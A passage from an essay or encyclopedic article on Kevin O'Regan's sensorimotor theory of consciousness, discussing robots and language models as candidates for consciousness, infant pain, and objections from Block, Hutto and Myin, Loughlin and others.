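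A language model that controls a robot is a stronger candidate. When the robot turns its camera, the image changes, so it has bodiliness. Grabbiness depends on the design. O'Regan wants a needle prick in the finger to interrupt whatever the model is doing, but a model that looks at the sensor readings only when it is ready for its next step would not be interrupted. Often a separate controller handles the fine movements and the language model receives only a summary. This does not count against the robot on O'Regan's account, because people too have access only to a summary of what their brains are doing. It is harder to establish whether the model knows what the robot is doing and what else it could attend to, or merely produces sentences that fit the situation.

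The table compares these systems. O'Regan gave the first five verdicts, the first jointly with Noë. The last two are inferences from his 2014 criterion.

| System | Sensory interaction | Uses it in decisions | Knows the wider context | Conscious of the quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-pong robot | Yes, but simple | Yes | No | No |
| Dishwashing robot that picks the sponge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
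| The same robot with a status line | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same robot, knowing what else it could attend to | Yes | Yes | Yes | People would be more willing to say so |
| iCub with classifier and grabbiness | Yes | Only classifies it | No | He said it would feel |
| Text-only language model | No | Nothing to use | Partly | No |
| Robot controlled by a language model | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |

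O'Regan expects machines to qualify. He sees no reason why machines should not be conscious "in the next decades", according to his abstract for a May 2021 lecture in the Swiss AI institute IDSIA's announcement, *Talk on Why machines will soon have phenomenal consciousness by Kevin O'Regan*. Thompson and Paine would object that a robot controlled by a language model still does not maintain itself or care what happens to it, but O'Regan's criterion requires neither.

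### Degrees of consciousness and the ethics of pain

Higher-order access requires mental faculties that babies and animals have to a lesser extent than adults. O'Regan concludes that if the word "conscious" is to mean the same for all of them, then children, newborns and animals are conscious to progressively lesser degrees. Creatures with lesser mental capacities would then not consciously experience pain as human adults do, "if at all", a result he calls uncomfortable.

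In a passage that Paine quotes from the 2011 book, O'Regan says that when a baby is hurt, its body pulls away and registers stress, and its crying signals that it needs help. But he thinks the baby does not yet have a structured "I" to know that these things are happening and make use of them. So he holds that the baby, considered as a self, does not feel anything in the way an adult does.

His remarks in the Barcelona interview suggest a less demanding standard for feeling. He compared the iCub to insects, mice and slugs, and said that where to draw the line between feeling and not feeling is a matter of choice. He added that it would be "sort of racist" to deny feeling to agents that have bodiliness, insubordinateness and grabbiness. A newborn has all three, so it feels its pain by this standard, whereas by his 2014 standard it barely does, if at all.

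Many people will take the second verdict as a reason to reject the theory, since they are more confident that a crying baby feels pain than of any definition of consciousness. Pain is especially awkward for O'Regan because it is so grabby that it can take over a creature's attention completely. It is hard to believe that pain hurts less because the creature doesn't know what else it might have attended to. O'Regan could reply that grabbiness gives an experience its presence, and that being conscious of the experience is a separate matter. But people who worry about whether a baby is hurting would not be reassured to learn that it lacks a concept of itself.

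O'Regan concludes that consciousness, because it comes in degrees, is a poor criterion for deciding whether babies need anaesthetics or what rights animals have, and that we have to look elsewhere for reasons to justify how we treat them. He does not conclude that babies can do without anaesthetics. In the 2014 chapter he does not say where to look for these reasons. One candidate is the stress response, which can harm an infant or an animal whether or not there is a self to know about it. A robot that passed the 2014 test would be more conscious of damage to its hand than a newborn is of an injury, but on O'Regan's view it would not follow that the robot has the stronger claim to protection.

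## Is cognitive access a hidden appeal to what needs explaining?

Critics of the access requirement make two charges that are easy to confuse. One is that access tacitly assumes consciousness, which would make O'Regan's account circular. The other is that it tacitly assumes cognition, understood as the manipulation of internal representations, which many sensorimotor theorists want to do without. In the 2014 chapter, O'Regan attributes the first charge to Block and the second to the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. The charges are independent, because a theory could define consciousness in terms of representations without being circular, or be circular without using representations.

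### Block's dilemma

In his debate with O'Regan, Block distinguishes activity, such as squeezing a sponge, from what he calls "cognizing", which is knowing or expecting what would happen if one moved. A sensorimotor theorist might appeal to either. O'Regan uses activity to explain the quality of an experience and cognizing to explain consciousness of that quality. Block suspects that sensorimotor theorists switch to cognizing whenever activity fails to explain something. For example, someone who dreams of red isn't moving a red object around under a lamp. If the theorist says instead that the dreamer expects certain changes, then cognizing has to explain the quality as well.

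Block aims his dilemma at this fallback position. Suppose experiencing red consists in grasping the laws that link movements to changes in sensory input. Grasping these laws requires thinking of the inputs and outputs in some way, and this way of thinking either involves experience or doesn't. If it does, perhaps because the person forms mental images of the inputs, the explanation of experience already contains experience. If it doesn't, a machine or an alien could think of human inputs and outputs in the same way and feel nothing, so grasping the laws would not be enough for experiencing red.

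O'Regan denies that cognitive access already contains the experience it is meant to explain. On his account, only the brain registers the sensorimotor laws. The person has access to a classification, while "the phenomenality itself resides in the actual doing".

This answers the dilemma as Block states it, but the same dilemma can be raised against the second part of the theory. The attentive washer has access to the fact that the sponge is soft. If this access already involves experience, the account is circular. If it doesn't, we can apparently imagine a robot that squeezes a sponge, classifies it as soft, uses this in its plans, knows what else it could attend to, and feels nothing. O'Regan has to deny that such a robot is possible, and Degenaar and O'Regan (2015) do deny it in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*. They consider it nonsensical to suppose that a being could exercise all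 our capacities for sensing and behaviour without conscious experience.

David Silverman, a philosopher who worked on O'Regan's research project, argues for this denial in *Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness* (2017). He holds that what it is like to be a creature is just what it is to perceive and think as that creature does, described from its own point of view. A supposed zombie perceives and thinks, so the description would not be empty. Silverman recognises that people who think zombies are possible will say this begs the question. It does seem to, since they doubt that a purely physical creature must have a point of view in the relevant sense. O'Regan's account therefore avoids the circularity, but only by relying on an identity that Block doesn't accept.

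### One law for red

Block also argues that O'Regan can't say which laws make up a quality without using experience to pick them out. He cites an experiment in which Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy showed people rectangular blocks at positions from 5 to 70 degrees away from the line of sight. When people reached for a block, their grip was about equally accurate across this range, but their ability to consciously tell the blocks apart was only about a tenth as good at 70 degrees as at 5. Some laws of visually guided action therefore seem not to contribute to how the edge of the visual field looks, and Block sees no way to exclude them except by asking what people experience.

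O'Regan does not exclude them. He holds that all the laws the brain is tuned to contribute to the quality of an experience, as long as they affect behaviour. On this view, gripping things accurately and avoiding puddles without looking down are part of what peripheral vision is like. Access is therefore not needed to select which laws count. A drawback is that the quality of an experience then includes abilities that people may not notice they have.

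Block's main challenge is to name one sensorimotor law common to seeing red, deliberately imagining red and dreaming of red, but absent when the colour is green. O'Regan first replied that brain systems are active in similar ways in all these cases. Block agreed, and pointed out that this was his own theory. O'Regan then said that in all these cases the brain registers the same law as applying, whether or not it does. A person looking at a red surface is actually engaged with it, while the brain of a person vividly imagining red is in the state it would be in if they were.

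Block answers that this still doesn't name a law. O'Regan's laws of colour concern light and movement, and a mental image may include neither. Block asks readers to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees anticlockwise and place it on top of a J. They should see an umbrella, but Block says his own image doesn't specify where the light comes from or what would happen if he moved his head. He adds that early visual areas are known to behave differently in imagery and perception, so the brain is not in the same state. O'Regan can accept some of this, because he thinks weak imagery involves no registered laws and is more like thinking. For vivid imagery and dreams, the three-by-three matrix for red would be an obvious candidate for the law they share with perception. But O'Regan never proposes it, and he would need evidence that a dreaming brain registers it.

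Block then argued that if these experiences share only a brain state, a brain in a vat that happened to be in the same state as his own would have his experiences, even if it had never had a body. He regards this as a capitulation, since other sensorimotor theorists firmly deny that a brain state could be enough. In the final reply of the debate, O'Regan accepted that the person in the vat would experience red, provided that the vat gave a perfect illusion of a physical environment and the brain had encoded the person's past, including having seen red things. But he still denied that the brain state *is* the experience. He said that the brain state usually enables an interaction, which is the experience, and that the person in the vat takes their situation to be such an interaction.

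Block's verdict is too strong in one respect. O'Regan can still explain why the state in the vat is an experience of red and not of green, because it is the state that normally goes with the laws of red. Block, by contrast, admits that nobody yet has the concepts for a neural explanation. But O'Regan can no longer answer the dilemma by saying that the feel always resides in the actual doing, because nobody in the vat is doing anything. The brain only registers laws that don't hold, and the person has access to the result. If the access supplies the feel, Block's dilemma applies. O'Regan would do better to say that the registering supplies it. He insists that registering is mere detection, with no representation or cognition, though Block complains that this is only a metaphor.

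### Interaction without access

Hutto and Myin defend radical enactivism. Myin had written several papers with O'Regan. According to Roberts's (2013) review of their book *Radicalizing Enactivism*, they hold that only the most linguistically sophisticated perception and thought has representational content, meaning conditions under which it is true or false. As Silverman explains their reasoning, brain states vary with things in the environment, much as the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make a state true or false of anything. They think that adding that brains have the function of exploiting these variations doesn't help, because a brain could exploit them without representing anything.

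If experience is basic in this sense and access requires representations, experience can't depend on access. Hutto and Myin therefore recommend keeping the sensorimotor contingencies and dropping access. They think appealing to access means giving in to the view of the mind as a representing device.

O'Regan is willing to give up representations and treat access as a further form of interaction, as long as something distinguishes conscious interactions from unconscious ones. Philosophers usually take access to mean that an internal representation is available to the brain's cognitive machinery, for example by being held in working memory. To treat it as interaction instead, Silverman proposes that access is a whole person's readiness to think about what they see, report it or act on it. He understands thought as an internal extension of conversation, and conversation as a learnt way of coordinating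 behaviour with others.

This proposal has to cover people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but may be unable to move at all. Silverman says that they are still disposed to report what they see and that paralysis merely prevents them. A dead person would also report things if they were alive, so he uses the patient's brain activity to distinguish the two. The brain activity grounds the disposition but is not itself the access. This seems a reasonable way to keep cognition without representations. Hutto and Myin may have little objection to it for adult humans, since they allow content where language is involved, and the harder disagreement is about creatures that can't speak.

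O'Regan's slippery slope argument is that if interaction alone were enough for feeling, thermostats, immune systems and missile guidance systems would all have to feel. A defender of interaction will want to draw the line higher. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has a fixed number of cells and well-defined nerve pathways, so perhaps it is only an automaton, but a frog or a mouse seems likely to feel something. One might say the difference is that the mouse is more complex, or that its brain is plastic and it can learn.

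O'Regan asks how plasticity or complexity could give a system feeling. An opponent could define feeling as being flexible, adaptable and complex, but then economies would have feeling too. If only some special degree of complexity counts, the opponent has to say what that degree is and why it amounts to feeling.

These are fair questions, but O'Regan also has to explain why knowing what else one could attend to should make a system feel. He would reply that this knowledge is part of what people mean by being conscious. Yet when his opponents give the same reply about complexity, he rejects it because economies surely don't feel. Many people are just as sure that frogs and newborn babies do feel, but O'Regan overrides the intuition about babies while relying on the one about economies. So the slippery slope argument makes a good case that not every lawful interaction is felt, but it doesn't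 show that the line belongs at higher-order access.

Some critics prefer a position in between. In *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Sensorimotor Approach. A Critical Account*, Dell'Anna and Paternoster (2013) agree with Thompson that consciousness comes in degrees, and reject O'Regan and Noë's claim that people are not conscious of anything outside the focus of attention. They imagine a man deep in conversation who never notices a background noise but moves away from it to talk more easily. His move away could count as evidence that he experienced the noise, even if he sincerely denied it. O'Regan could accommodate this if access is a continuum, but he would then have to say the same about the absorbed washer.

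The dispute with radical enactivism continued in 2021, when Noë replied to Hutto and Myin's criticisms of his own version of the theory and said he was not persuaded that their alternative could succeed. Netland (2022), in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception*, criticises Degenaar and O'Regan on different grounds. He argues that their theory doesn't adequately account for the meaning that perceived things have, and that the perceiving subject must be understood as a living body. Adding access wouldn't answer this objection, because a machine could have access without being alive.

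### The hacked car

Loughlin thinks that to explain why anything an agent does involves experience, the theory has to give a necessary and sufficient condition. He argues that access may be necessary but isn't sufficient.

Loughlin's example is a self-driving car. Hackers have tampered with its computer so that the car keeps accelerating until it breaks the speed limit. The computer detects that a traffic light is turning red and has to brake hard. He grants the computer everything O'Regan's 2011 account requires: it is disposed to brake, it has access to this fact, and it has a rudimentary self.

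Loughlin then considers what would happen if we removed the computer's access to its own access. This would also remove its self, because such access implies that the agent can choose among several behaviours. He infers that access alone isn't sufficient for experience, since a self is needed too. Other things may also be needed, perhaps even the car's alignment with nearby traffic. Whatever conditions we pick, we can still ask why they should be sufficient, and O'Regan doesn't tell us. Loughlin runs the same argument against the simpler 2015 definition, now giving the computer the ability to diagnose the hack, protect itself against other hacks and answer questions in spoken English. He concludes that the car is a counterexample, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim.

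The inference about the self is mistaken. If access to access implies a self, anything with such access has a self, so the need for a self is no reason to think that access is insufficient.

The car isn't a counterexample either. A counterexample would have access but lack experience. Loughlin stipulates that the car has access, but his only ground for saying that it lacks experience is that nobody has identified a sufficient condition for experience. The car could still feel something, just as a patient could have died from a drug even if doctors don't know what dose is fatal.

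He has a stronger point when he asks why any particular set of conditions should be sufficient. O'Regan would reply that he is giving a definition, as biologists did for life. That will satisfy readers who find the definition natural. For others, the hacked car is a useful test, because it is easy to grant that the computer has access to its own dispositions and still wonder whether it feels anything.

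### Experience as something we do

Loughlin thinks the theory should stop trying to explain why experience accompanies doing, and should reject the question instead. On the identity view, which he developed with Myin, experience is something an agent does, so it makes no sense to ask why the two occur together. On this view, agents also don't need access to what they are doing in order to experience it.

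His main examples are pains, such as the pain of stepping barefoot on a piece of Lego. It is sudden, takes over the person's experience and occurs against their will, a combination he calls "forced immediacy". He explains this by what the person is doing. They are walking carelessly, so they step on the brick unprepared. Someone who steps on it deliberately is doing something different, and their pain does not occur against their will.

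Loughlin accepts that some things people do, such as being careless or washing up with a sponge while absorbed in conversation, are not experiences. He therefore needs a way to separate the doings that are experiences from those that aren't, which O'Regan does with access. In the Lego example, Loughlin appeals to the sudden acquisition of new sensorimotor know-how. But he acknowledges that looking at a bicycle and squeezing a sponge can be experiences without involving this. Someone washing up attentively squeezes the sponge with the same know-how as someone who is busy chatting. The obvious difference in what they do is that only the attentive washer uses the softness in thinking about their situation, which is access. Loughlin considers treating access as a kind of doing, but finds its role unclear and prefers to drop it.

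Loughlin also wants to exclude robots like Clark and Toribio's ping-pong player. Such a robot, he says, follows pre-programmed routines and would fail if we asked it to pick up cups, because it can't acquire new know-how. But in the passage he quotes, the robot "learns about its own sensorimotor contingencies". His reason for excluding it doesn't apply to the robot as described, and it certainly doesn't apply to a robot that learns to pick up cups. *The Sensorimotor Account of Sensory Consciousness* (2016) presents a family of robot experiments based on a computational model of sensorimotor contingencies and discusses them in connection with machine consciousness.

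If learning is enough, the identity view implies that a robot has experience when Loughlin says it has none. If it isn't, he needs a further condition, and we can ask why that condition should be sufficient. If he replies that identities don't need explaining, O'Regan can say the same about his own view, on which being conscious of softness just is interacting with something soft while having access to the interaction. So the appeal to identity gives no reason to drop the access requirement.

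The identity view has one advantage over the position O'Regan held by the end of his debate with Block. Suppose a surgeon causes pain by stimulating the brain of a motionless patient. Loughlin says the pain can still be a doing, because the patient's history of doings helps explain why they feel it. This preserves the link between experience and real interaction, which O'Regan loosened when he accepted that a brain in a vat could have experiences. It also seems to commit Loughlin to saying that an exact copy of the patient's brain, formed by chance and with no history, would feel nothing.

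### "Potential conscious access"

O'Regan's account looks most circular in the 2014 chapter, where he claims that phenomenal consciousness is nothing more than "potential conscious access" to certain facts. These facts include the sense involved, the particular quality and the properties that give an interaction its presence. If "conscious" here means phenomenally conscious, he has defined phenomenal consciousness in terms of itself. If it means that the person must be conscious of the access, then on his own theory they need access to that access, and so on without end.

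A more charitable reading is that "conscious access" is shorthand for higher-order access. The surrounding text supports this, since O'Regan defines conscious phenomenal experience in the next paragraph as higher-order access to a sensorimotor interaction, and in the conclusion he writes only of "potential access" to latent facts. By his definition, higher-order access to a fact means using it in rational behaviour while other facts about one's situation are available to use. This definition doesn't refer to experience, so on this reading the claim isn't circular.

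The word "potential" causes more trouble. The washer absorbed in television has potential higher-order access to all the facts on the list, because they could turn their attention to the sponge at any moment. Taken literally, the claim therefore implies that they are phenomenally conscious of the softness, which O'Regan denies. He probably means that the person must have *actual* higher-order access to the main fact, that the sponge is soft, and potential access to the rest. This reading fits the other passages.

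O'Regan's account could still be circular because of the words he uses to explain higher-order access. The washer "attends" to the softness and "knows" what they are doing, and people often use both words for things they do consciously. He needs senses that don't presuppose consciousness, such as selecting one fact over others and being able to act on it. He seems to have such senses in mind, since he requires a dishwashing robot to give evidence of what it knows. If the words are understood this way, a critic can't object that the definition already assumes experience, and has to argue that an agent could satisfy it without having any experience.
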